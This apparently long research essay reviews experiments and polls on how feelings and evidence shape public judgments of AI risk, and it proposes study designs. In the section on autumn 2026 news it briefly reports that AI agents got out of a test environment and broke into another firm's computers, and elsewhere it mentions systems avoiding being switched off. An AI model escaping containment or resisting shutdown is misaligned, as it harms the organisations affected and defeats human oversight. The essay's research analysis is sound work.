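Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about either catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ between groups.

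Participants rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed some of these ratings relative to the control group's.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 (not significant) |
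| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | | −0.42 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four of them would be significant by chance even if all were false. The correction matters most for the −0.42 in Study 2, the only result that looks like distraction. That result narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

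Headlines about extinction did not consistently make people less concerned about bias or misinformation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this does not show whether such warnings distract institutions, for example when they decide which research to fund.

The effect on beliefs about catastrophe was small, at a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, or about 6% of the range. Study 3 used a ten-point scale for the same question. Even though participants had just read five warnings in a row, the change was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and was not significant after correction.

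It is also unclear which belief the headlines changed. The capability question asked how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which combines two beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after Study 1 and added the separate questions about likelihood and impact. But for catastrophe itself, their article gives regression results only for capability. Someone who read the headlines may have concluded that AI could destroy humanity without thinking it any more likely that it will.

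In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people worry much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. Participants' ratings of the two differed on capability and likelihood, but they rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as that of present harms. That is a strange answer if they were picturing the end of humanity, and it resembles the German survey in which people rated AI that destroys humanity below AI that watches their private lives.

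In Study 1, the catastrophe headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. The headlines may have made people uneasy about AI in general, or people may have reasoned that a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity could also spread misinformation. Study 2 measured feelings toward AI, which might have helped distinguish these explanations, but the article doesn't report the result. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers could check.

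### Articles for and against AI

Longer texts seem to change people's judgments more. In an American experiment in May 2024, some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Others read a similarly long article on how it would harm the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Participants then rated AI's future effects on those areas and on quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive).

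The favourable article raised this rating by 0.40 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 0.80. When people weighed AI's benefits against its risks, the favourable article moved them 0.24 points toward the benefits and the unfavourable one moved them 0.67 points toward the risks. The published results give the same two figures for support for developing AI, so one of the pairs may be a copying error.

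The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. This may be why the control group had 1,330 members and the article groups only 829 and 877. People who are willing to read 400 words may differ from people who are not, in which case the article groups differed from the control group in more than what they read. Comparing the two article groups with each other is safer because the same rule applied to both. Readers of the favourable article rated AI's effects 1.20 points higher than readers of the unfavourable one, and their balance of benefit and risk was 0.91 points more favourable.

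Those are large differences for one short text. In an earlier experiment with single sentences, support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message, 59% among those who read a hopeful sentence, and 55% among those who read a sentence warning, among other things, that AI could end humanity.

Readers of the unfavourable article were also less inclined to think that science can overcome almost any problem (by 0.22 points), and more inclined to agree that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI (by 0.31). The favourable article changed neither answer. Efendic and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their replication of the nuclear power experiment, where information about risk had a more reliable effect than information about benefit. But nobody established that the two AI articles were equally persuasive, so the unfavourable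 one may have had more effect because its argument was stronger, whatever people feel about danger.

The experiment can't separate the effect of feeling from the effect of information. The unfavourable article combined claims about errors and surveillance with emotive images such as unfeeling robots, and the researchers did not ask readers how they felt.

### From electricity use to the future of humanity

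If a general feeling shapes judgments about AI, bad news on one subject should make AI look worse on others. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) provide some evidence in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text from a scientist or a journalist. The positive text described how AI can save energy, and the negative one how much electricity it uses. Participants then rated the effect they expected AI to have, from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive). The table shows how the messages changed their answers.

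| Expected effect of AI on … | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| the participant's own life | +3.3 (not significant) | −5.7 |
| the participant's own work | −2.3 (not significant) | −5.7 |

The negative message did not directly address humanity's future, but it lowered expectations for humanity by just over a third as much as it lowered expectations for the environment. Environmental damage also harms humanity, so a person who has just learned that AI uses a great deal of electricity has an obvious reason to lower both ratings, even though the pattern looks like the affect heuristic.

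Expectations about work are the most informative test, because AI's electricity use has almost no bearing on what it will do to someone's job, but the evidence there is also the weakest. Those expectations fell by only 5.7 points on a 200-point scale, and the drop is not statistically significant without control variables such as demographics and earlier use of AI.

The positive message did not improve people's expectations for humanity. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may be because it concerned energy efficiency in buildings, while the negative message concerned AI in general. Yet people who read the positive message were more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription (+8.0 points), even though chatbots are unrelated to energy efficiency in buildings. Brodeur and colleagues infer that consumers put very different technologies into a single category called "AI".

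It made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. This is weak evidence that trust in the source matters little, because the journalist was also reporting scientists' findings. Comparing a message from an AI company with one from an independent tester would have been a stronger test.

All four versions of the message made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Apparently, learning a little can make people realize how much they don't know. This is another reason to be careful about using self-rated knowledge to predict concern.

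### An AI that acts on its own

A message can also change what people believe an AI is like, without calling it dangerous. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 2,702 Americans in total, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and searches for information. Some versions described Corion as autonomous, able to turn itself on and change its own goals, and some described it as sentient, able to feel pleasure or irritation. Experiment 1 varied only autonomy, Experiment 2 varied only sentience, and the other two varied both.

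Participants then rated statements about how harmful AI in general may be, such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". The table shows the effects in standard deviations. Those for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | |
| 2 | 256 | | +0.32 |
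| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | Not significant |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | Not significant |

In each experiment, reading about an autonomous AI made people see AI as slightly more harmful. The effect was smallest in the largest experiment, which is probably the best guide to its real size. The descriptions strongly changed how people saw Corion, the imaginary assistant, raising ratings of its autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100 in Experiment 1. But people evidently, and reasonably, didn't treat one imaginary assistant as strong evidence about AI as a whole.

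Sentience raised perceived harm only in Experiment 2, where participants learned nothing about Corion's autonomy. Many seem to have inferred autonomy from sentience, because they rated the sentient Corion as far more autonomous than the unfeeling one. When the text specified autonomy separately, sentience made no detectable difference to perceived harm. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people find sentient AI threatening partly because they assume it also acts independently. If so, the worry follows from a belief about what the system can do. The experiments did not measure fear, so they can't show whether this belief affected judgments of harm through fear.

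Describing Corion as autonomous did not significantly increase support for banning advanced AI, even though people who saw more harm in AI were much more likely to support bans (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). The experiments could not have detected the effect of perceived harm on support, so this result doesn't show that perceived harm has no effect. In Experiment 1, the description raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations. If the correlation of 0.51 between harm and support were entirely causal, support should have risen by 0.28 × 0.51 = 0.14 standard deviations. It rose by 0.12, which is close to that prediction but far too small to distinguish from zero with 254 people.

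### The missing mood experiment

None of these experiments changed people's feelings separately from their information. The cleanest way to do this is to put people in a mood unrelated to AI and then ask them how dangerous AI is. No published experiment appears to have done so.

Some experiments have induced emotions to study trust in technology, which is not the same as judging AI safe. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* describes a study that used a writing task, such as spending 12 minutes describing a happy or an angry memory. As the title indicates, happiness increased affective trust in a car's talking assistant. *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust* mentions an earlier experiment that induced a good or bad mood.

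Experiments outside AI give little reason to expect a large effect of mood. In one, people who watched a news report about a car crash felt worse than people who watched one about train schedules, but were no more or less willing to gamble instead of taking a certain $5. Masters et al. (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, found that emotions from one situation affected later decisions about risk only among men, and they doubt some of the links that earlier researchers claimed. However, mood could affect how people judge a risk without affecting whether they take it.

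*Investigation of the Effect of Incidental Fear Privacy Behavioral Intention* (2020) reports that fear and happiness both made people more inclined to protect their privacy than a neutral state did, and by similar amounts. Earlier studies compared only frightened people with happy ones, and so found almost no difference. The missing experiment on AI would therefore need a neutral group as well. It would need nearly 400 people in each group, or about 1,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups.

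A clear result would still concern incidental affect, not feelings toward AI itself. Researchers could also try to change feelings toward AI without giving information, for instance by repeatedly showing an AI system's name beside pleasant photographs to some participants and unpleasant ones to others. If the second group then judged the system more dangerous, reasoning would be an unlikely explanation.

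### American opinion from 2021 to 2026

The longest series on concern about AI comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results by age. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

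| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Almost all of the rise happened between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, and the figure has barely moved since. Pew published the 2026 result in August, but *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the interview dates as 22 to 28 June, before the alarming news of that autumn. The survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the change from 50% to 52% could easily be chance. The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the result was so close to 2022's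 that the wording probably mattered little.

Overall concern has stayed flat in the three years since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

Expectations about jobs may be part of the answer. In Pew surveys, the share of respondents who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The table shows the percentage-point changes between those years, with age groups ordered by how much their job expectations worsened.

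| Age | Expect fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The age groups fall in the same order in both columns. With four groups, that would happen by chance one time in 24, so the pattern is only suggestive. Young people could have grown more concerned because they came to expect fewer jobs. The pattern also fits the reverse explanation, that people who come to dislike AI become more likely to believe it will reduce the number of jobs.

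The trend among young adults also counts against the idea that familiarity with AI reduces concern. McClain and Park note that most adults under 30 use chatbots, yet concern has risen most in this age group.

Pew's question measures the balance between concern and enthusiasm, not perceived risk. A person can move into the "more concerned" group by losing enthusiasm, without seeing any new danger. It also doesn't measure what people are concerned about, and many of them may have modest harms in mind. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 51% of Americans in 2025 were highly concerned that people would get worse at doing things on their own.

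### The polls of autumn 2026

The results of several AI polls from September and October 2026 sound more dramatic. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

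These figures and Pew's 52% come from different questions, so together they don't show that concern is rising month by month. Someone can think AI is developing too fast because of data centres or jobs, and can want it under human control without expecting it to escape. Quinnipiac's 73% is hard to compare even with earlier questions about extinction. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with because something can threaten human survival without ending it. Some of the 27-point gap may be a real change, but nobody can tell how much.

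The few surveys that have repeated a question show a small change at most. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos had asked since March whether AI was having a negative impact on society. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% said it was in September, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, a gap of three points or more would appear roughly one time in eight even if opinion had not changed. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and describes this as little changed since its March poll.

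Americans were clearly worried about AI in the autumn of 2026, but the evidence that they had become more worried since the spring is weaker than it appears from the headlines.

### Feeling and evidence arrived together

Even if later polls confirm a substantial rise during 2026, it would be hard to say whether feeling or evidence caused it. Reuters lists some of what people had been hearing. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents got out of a test environment during the summer and broke into another firm's computers. A researcher had left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, had put the chance of that within a decade above 10%. AI companies were also calling for slower development, and 69% of respondents said they had followed that news.

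A person could reasonably have become more concerned after hearing this without feeling any fear. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that AI companies can't reliably contain their systems, and that a break-in of this kind had a 60% chance of happening within the year if they can't contain them and a 10% chance if they can. After the news, that person's probability that companies can't reliably contain their systems should rise to (0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10), or 60%.

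But the same news could also be expected to provoke dread, because it involved a new technology, a loss of control and an insider warning of extinction. Someone who took in none of the details might still have felt worse about AI and therefore judged it more dangerous. The news may also have changed trust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. All three explanations predict more concern, so a rise in concern isn't evidence for one over the others. The 2023 jump is hard to interpret for the same reason, because ChatGPT gave people their first experience of a capable chatbot around the time leading scientists and executives began to warn of extinction.

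The Quinnipiac University Poll offers weak evidence that Americans were not simply reacting to whatever was most frightening. If the news had mainly spread a bad feeling about AI, people should also have become more pessimistic about its effects on their daily lives, but the poll found little change there. People were also more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing harm (33%), even though the poll followed warnings about rogue agents. The evidence would be much stronger if the question about human survival also had an earlier result, so that changes in the answers to it and to the question about daily life could be compared.

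Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would not settle the matter, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to follow news about it. Interviewing the same people before and after an incident would work better, especially if the incident turned out to be less serious than first reported. People who had responded to the evidence should then become less concerned. If people accepted the correction but still judged AI to be as dangerous as they had before the correction, the evidence alone could not explain their concern.

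## What the correlations can and cannot establish

People who dislike, fear or distrust AI usually judge it more dangerous than others do. This correlation doesn't establish that their feelings cause the judgment or that they exaggerate the danger. Whether they exaggerate depends on how dangerous AI actually is, not on why they believe it is dangerous.

### Three explanations of one correlation

Suppose that negative feeling toward AI and judged risk correlate at 0.6, and that none of this correlation comes from answering habits or overlapping questions. Suppose also that both measures are standardised, so each has a standard deviation of 1.

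People's feelings about AI may cause their judgments of its risk, as when someone finds chatbots creepy and therefore calls them dangerous. The judgment may also come first, as when an argument persuades someone that future AI systems will be dangerous, and they come to dislike AI as a result. Or both may come from something the person has heard about AI, whether true or false. For example, someone who reads that an AI agent broke into a company's computers may feel worse about AI and also rate it riskier.

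| Model | Strength of each path | Correlation it implies | Change in judged risk if feeling alone rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling causes judgment | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Judgment causes feeling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shared evidence causes both | 0.775 and 0.775 | 0.775 × 0.775 = 0.6 | 0 |

All three models fit the survey equally well, but they make different predictions about the effect of changing only people's feelings. For example, a company might give its chatbot a friendlier name and more cheerful advertisements. If these made people like AI more without telling them anything about its safety, the first model predicts that people would judge AI to be less risky, while the other two predict no change.

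A larger survey wouldn't help. With a million respondents, researchers would know the correlation very precisely, and all three models would still imply it.

Evidence could also affect both feeling and judgment while feeling has its own effect on judgment. If evidence affects feeling with a strength of 0.8 and judgment with 0.5, and feeling adds an effect of 0.2 on judgment, the correlation is again 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Raising feeling alone would then raise judged risk by 0.2. So the same correlation is compatible with a large effect of feeling, a small one or none. The two models of trust from research on gene technology are hard to tell apart for the same reason.

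### Why adding a mediator does not settle it

Researchers often try to go beyond correlation with mediation analysis, which places a third variable (the mediator) between the other two. But they usually have to assume the order of the three variables, and studies of AI have assumed opposite orders.

Babiker, Almourad and colleagues, in *Do emotions matter in AI?*, assumed that perceived risk affects people's emotional response, which then affects their trust. They surveyed 316 people in the UK and 323 in the Arab Gulf states. In the British sample, emotional response accounted for the whole link between risk and trust when the AI did little on its own and a failure would do little harm. In the other three British scenarios, and in all four Gulf ones, it accounted for part of the link. Reani and colleagues, who studied the investment chatbot, assumed that trust affects perceived risk. In their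 model, people have more confidence in the competence of a chatbot that seems human, and so see less risk. That pathway doesn't exist if people instead lose confidence in a chatbot because they think its advice is risky.

Even when feeling fully accounts for the correlation between perceived risk and trust, the correlations don't show which causes which. Suppose positive feeling about AI correlates at −0.6 with perceived risk and +0.5 with trust, and risk and trust correlate at −0.3. Feeling then accounts for the whole link between risk and trust, since −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3, but three causal orders predict that same value. Seeing danger may make people feel worse about AI and so trust it less, distrust may make them feel worse about it and so see more danger, or feeling may shape both judgments, as the affect heuristic implies.

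Some researchers reverse the arrows in a mediation model and keep whichever version has the larger indirect effect, meaning the effect that runs through the mediator. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, show that this method can select the wrong model. In their invented example, the true indirect effect was 0.04. Swapping the mediator and the outcome raised the estimate to 0.65, although the wrong model fitted the correlations exactly as well as the true one.

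They also counted the causal models that fit equally well when three variables all correlate. There are six if nothing outside the variables affects more than one of them, and 109 if hidden common causes are possible. Researchers could estimate the effects in only 25 of the 109. Randomly assigning the first variable cuts the 109 to five, but these still include models in which the outcome affects the mediator or a hidden cause affects both. Tong and Sopory's experiment on skin-cancer screening leaves this uncertainty because it randomised messages but not feelings.

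Even if the first variable is known to come before the second and the second before the third, eight of the 25 models remain, because hidden causes could still link the variables. Most surveys about AI don't establish this order. Maxwell and Cole (2007) point out that mediation is by definition a change over time. A survey that measures everything at once gives the same answer as one that follows people over time only under special conditions, and researchers often can't justify assuming that those conditions hold.

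### Variation is not error

Even if an experiment showed that people's feelings about AI affect how risky they judge it to be, this wouldn't show that they overestimate the danger.

Suppose four people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%, and that those who dislike AI more give higher estimates. Their average is 15%. If each of them added 20 percentage points, the average would be 35%, but the correlation with dislike would be the same. A correlation depends only on how far each person is from the average, and those distances wouldn't change.

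The first set of estimates averages 15% and the second averages 35%. Which set is right on average, if either, depends on the true chance, but the correlation is the same whether that chance is 15%, 35% or one in a million, so it can't be evidence for any of them.

A mistake that everyone shares might not produce a correlation. If films had frightened everyone equally, and this fear had added 20 points to every estimate, fear would not predict who gave higher estimates because it would not vary between people. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that people are judging calmly or correctly.

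People who feel neutral about AI do not necessarily give undistorted estimates of its risk. They may feel neutral because they have weighed the evidence or because they have never thought about it. And if AI really is very dangerous, it may be unusual to know this and still feel neutral.

### Liking can distort judgment too

The affect heuristic covers liking as well as dislike, so anyone who uses it to dismiss worry about AI has to apply it to confidence in AI too.

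Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of some harm, and each step up a scale of dislike for AI, from −3 to +3, adds five points to a person's estimate. Estimates would run from 5% among the people who like AI most to 35% among those who dislike it most. A group with an average dislike of +1 would give an average estimate of 25%, which is too high, while a group with an average of −1 would give 15%, which is too low. The direction of the average error therefore depends on who is in the group. The Americans whom Coelho and colleagues asked about a technological singularity had a slightly favourable view of AI on average, so in this example their average estimate would be too low.

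The clearest experimental evidence outside AI is about favourable feelings. Efendic and colleagues found that reading that a technology's benefits were high lowered its judged risk, but reading that they were low did not raise it. The text about low benefits should have made people like the technology less, so this result doesn't support the idea that dislike raises judged risk. An experiment on AI by Brodeur and colleagues found the opposite pattern: bad news about electricity use lowered people's expectations for humanity, but good news about energy savings did not raise them. Together, these results don't justify assuming that either favourable or unfavourable feelings distort judgement more.

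Experts have feelings about AI too. In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, Roeser notes that enthusiasm for a technology can bias the people who develop it, as can pressure to secure funding, jobs and prestige. Roeser suggests that experts counter this by trying to take the point of view of the people the technology might harm.

### When feelings should reduce confidence

The research is still relevant to whether people are right about AI risk. If a feeling changes someone's judgment without giving them new evidence, that judgment is a weaker guide to the facts.

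Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and a careful reviewer calls 80% of dangerous systems and 30% of safe ones dangerous. The chance rises to 40% if the reviewer calls this system dangerous and falls to 7% if the reviewer calls it safe. Now suppose that in 40% of cases the verdict depends only on the reviewer's mood, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A verdict of "dangerous" then raises the chance only to 31%, and a verdict of "safe" lowers it only to 11%.

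The influence of mood brings both figures closer to the original 20%. It is a reason to rely less on the reviewer's verdict, whatever it is, but not to believe its opposite. If the reviewer's moods were mostly bad, a warning should be discounted more and a reassurance less.

Some experiments suggest that feelings do have such an effect. Sobkow, Traczyk and Zaleskiewicz (2016), in *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception*, had 32 students repeatedly subtract a two-digit number from a four-digit one, aloud and under time pressure, while believing that someone would analyse a video of their answers. They then rated everyday risks at 7.11 out of 10, compared with 6.78 after an easy counting task. The arithmetic gave them no information about those risks, so stress is a plausible cause. But the difference was small, and the students were no less willing to take the risks themselves.

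A much larger body of research points to a modest effect. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute) combines results from 9,544 people. Fear and anxiety were associated with fewer risky choices and higher estimates of risk, with an average correlation of 0.22. In experiments that induced fear, the average was about 0.15, equivalent to a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between a frightened group and a comparison group of equal size. If estimates of a danger had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that difference would be about six points. The results varied greatly between studies, mostly for reasons Wake and colleagues could not identify, so the effect for AI could be larger, smaller or absent.

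The evidence is weaker still for clearly bad events, which include an AI catastrophe. Lu and colleagues repeated three well-known studies of emotion and risk with 780 Americans. Emotions were related to optimism in the predicted way for positive and ambiguous events, but not for negative ones.

In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, warnings of existential risk from AI raised perceived risk most when their tone was fearful, and less when it was hopeful. The feelings evoked by each tone could explain the difference. But the fearful version may also have given people more reason to think the danger was real, since a hopeful message usually implies that someone can do something about it.

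Professional judgments can also change without new evidence. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a mental patient. When they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused. When they read the same risk as a 20% chance, only 21% refused. Slovic and colleagues think the first wording brings frightening images of violent people to mind, although the study varied only the wording, not the fear. Whatever the cause, this sensitivity to wording makes the judgments less reliable.

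### What emotions can get right

Feelings can also respond to real features of a hazard. Slovic and colleagues argue that people relied on instinct and gut feeling to tell whether an animal was safe to approach long before probability theory existed. They also argue that people can't use analysis rationally without some guidance from feeling. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people with a kind of brain damage that left their intelligence test scores unchanged but stopped them from feeling emotions. In a gambling task, they took risks that most people find unacceptable. This shows that lacking emotions can lead to bad decisions, but not that any particular fear is accurate.

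Roeser argues that emotions can themselves be a form of knowledge, whereas Slovic treats feeling as a useful shortcut that analysis should correct. Guilt, for instance, consists of both an unpleasant feeling and a belief that one has done wrong. In Roeser's view, sympathy and indignation can likewise make people aware that a risk is unfair, or that someone has imposed it on others without their consent, neither of which a calculation of expected deaths includes.

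Some of Slovic's earlier research supports this. Members of the public gave estimates close to experts' when asked how many people an activity kills each year, but quite different answers when asked how risky it was. They evidently took "risk" to include other things besides deaths, such as whether people choose the risk and whether the benefits go to those who bear it.

This could explain why Germans rated AI that supervises their private lives as riskier than AI that destroys humanity. If they meant that surveillance is especially objectionable, their answer is a moral judgment, and a count of expected deaths is the wrong thing to compare it with.

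But the argument is a better defense of some beliefs about AI than of others. Roeser (2020), in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, calls emotions a "fallible, but important source of knowledge" and says that they help people see what matters morally, but that finding out the facts takes empirical knowledge. Roeser's theory therefore gives no reason to trust a frightened person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction within 50 years more than a calm person's, because that is a question of fact. Indignation could be informative about whether companies may expose everybody to a 5% chance of extinction, which is a moral question.

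Roeser also regards fear as ambiguous. It can point to a real danger, but a fear of flying often survives good evidence that planes are safe. To show that fear can be rational, Roeser cites a survey in which scientists worried more than the public about nanotechnology, presumably because they understood it better. AI researchers, however, see less risk in AI than the public does on average, which by the same reasoning should count against the fear of AI. Enthusiasm might bias AI researchers, but something similar could have biased the scientists in the nanotechnology survey, so neither group's feelings can replace checking the facts.

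### Experts and arguments

Most of the studies tested members of the public, so their results may not apply to people who have studied AI for years. Two findings suggest that reliance on general feeling varies. Brauner and colleagues found a weaker inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit among AI researchers than among the German public. Skagerlund and colleagues also tested university students and found a weaker inverse relation among those who were better at noticing and overriding an intuitive wrong answer. But Sleboda and Lagerkvist found an inverse relation only among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, so the role of reflection is unclear. The psychiatrists' decisions about discharging patients show that professional training doesn't remove such effects.

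Correlations between people's feelings and their perception of AI risk also cannot establish whether the arguments for that risk are sound. A passenger who is afraid of flying might inspect the plane's wing out of fear and find a missing bolt. The fear explains why the passenger looked, but the bolt is missing whether or not anyone is afraid. Similarly, someone may accept the argument from instrumental convergence because AI frightens them, and the argument may still be sound. That depends on whether systems with very different goals would try to avoid being switched off, which surveys of people's feelings cannot determine.

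Experts' feelings matter most to readers who can't assess the argument themselves and have to rely on expert opinion. An expert who is afraid may check the reasons for worry less strictly than the reasons for calm, and an enthusiastic one may do the reverse. If so, agreement among experts who mostly share one feeling is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Tests that would tell the explanations apart

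Four kinds of study could show more than another survey of attitudes. The table gives the results that each side should expect.

| Test | If feeling drives judged risk | If evidence drives judged risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frighten people about something unrelated to AI | They judge AI riskier | They judge AI as before |
| Interview the same people before and after events | Earlier feelings predict later changes in judged risk | Judged risk changes with what people learn, whatever they felt earlier |
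| Vary the strength of the evidence and the tone separately | Tone matters more | Strength matters more |
| Score forecasts against outcomes | People with strong feelings forecast worse | People with strong feelings forecast as well as others, or better |

Nobody seems to have run the mood experiment for AI. A useful addition would be to remind half the participants where their mood came from. The review *The Arithmetic of Emotion* reports that such reminders reduce a mood's influence on judgment. If participants had been treating an unrelated mood as information about AI, the reminder should weaken its effect on their answers.

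A null result from a mood experiment would be hard to interpret. *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions* (Ferrer and Ellis, 2021) combined eight experiments with 5,336 participants. Anger about the threat being judged raised its perceived risk, but anger about something else lowered it. When both kinds of emotion worked in the same direction, emotion about the threat itself had the larger effect. A mood experiment could therefore find no effect even if feelings about AI do affect judgments of AI, and an experiment that used anger instead of fear could even find the opposite effect.

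Interviewing the same people twice, say in January and June, could help show whether feelings about AI shape risk ratings or the other way round. If feelings come first, then among people who gave the same rating in January, those who felt worse about AI should give higher ratings by June. If judgment comes first, then among people who felt the same in January, those who rated the risk higher should feel worse by June. Researchers would also need to record what people read between interviews, because someone who dislikes AI may seek out alarming news, and the news, rather than the dislike itself, could raise their rating.

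A panel on AI could include unrelated hazards to check whether a correlation reflects general pessimism. For example, in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) asked 973 Americans in November 2001 to estimate the probability of eight events over the next 12 months. Being within 100 miles of the World Trade Center was related to people's estimates for terrorism but not to their estimates for routine risks such as other violent crime. If being near the attack had simply made people more pessimistic, it should have affected both.

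In *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) followed Americans until late 2002 and found that their estimates of terror risk changed in ways consistent with the experiences they reported. We would expect this if people respond to evidence, but experiences can also change how people feel.

To test whether views respond to evidence, researchers can measure each person's views before and after providing new information. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used this design with reading packets. One packet stressed AI's risks, to check whether a single reading session could change views enough to detect. To separate the effect of evidence from that of feeling, a study would also need to present strong and weak evidence, each in a dry and a frightening version.

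Suppose participants start with a 20% estimate that AI is dangerous, and that the weak evidence is 1.5 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, and the strong evidence six times as likely. People who responded only to the evidence would move to 27% after the weak evidence and 60% after the strong, whatever the tone. If they responded only to the tone, they would give higher estimates after the frightening version, and the strength of the evidence would make no difference. Most people would probably respond to both, and the study would measure how much each affects them. It should also include reassuring evidence, to test whether enthusiasts respond to warnings as readily as worried people respond to good news.

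Slovic and colleagues found this kind of difference in research on chemicals. Toxicologists' judgments of cancer risk depended on how much of a substance people were exposed to, while the public was more likely to consider any exposure quite risky. The dose provides a standard for assessing these judgments that a correlation between feeling and perceived risk lacks. But a person who distrusts the source of the figures may have good reason to respond to them weakly, so researchers would also have to measure trust.

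Of the four tests, only **forecasts with known outcomes** can show whether people's estimates are too high on average. Participants would give probabilities for many events in the coming year, such as a serious cyberattack by an AI agent or a large round of layoffs that a company attributes to AI. Participants in the 2001 terrorism survey answered questions of this form.

Suppose people who dislike AI give the harmful events an average probability of 35%, and people who like it give them 15%. If 15% of the events happen, those who dislike AI overestimated the risk by 20 points. If 35% happen, those who like it underestimated the risk by 20 points. If 25% happen, both groups were wrong by 10 points in opposite directions. The correlation between feeling and the estimates would be the same in all three cases, so we would need to know the outcomes to tell which group, if either, was more accurate.

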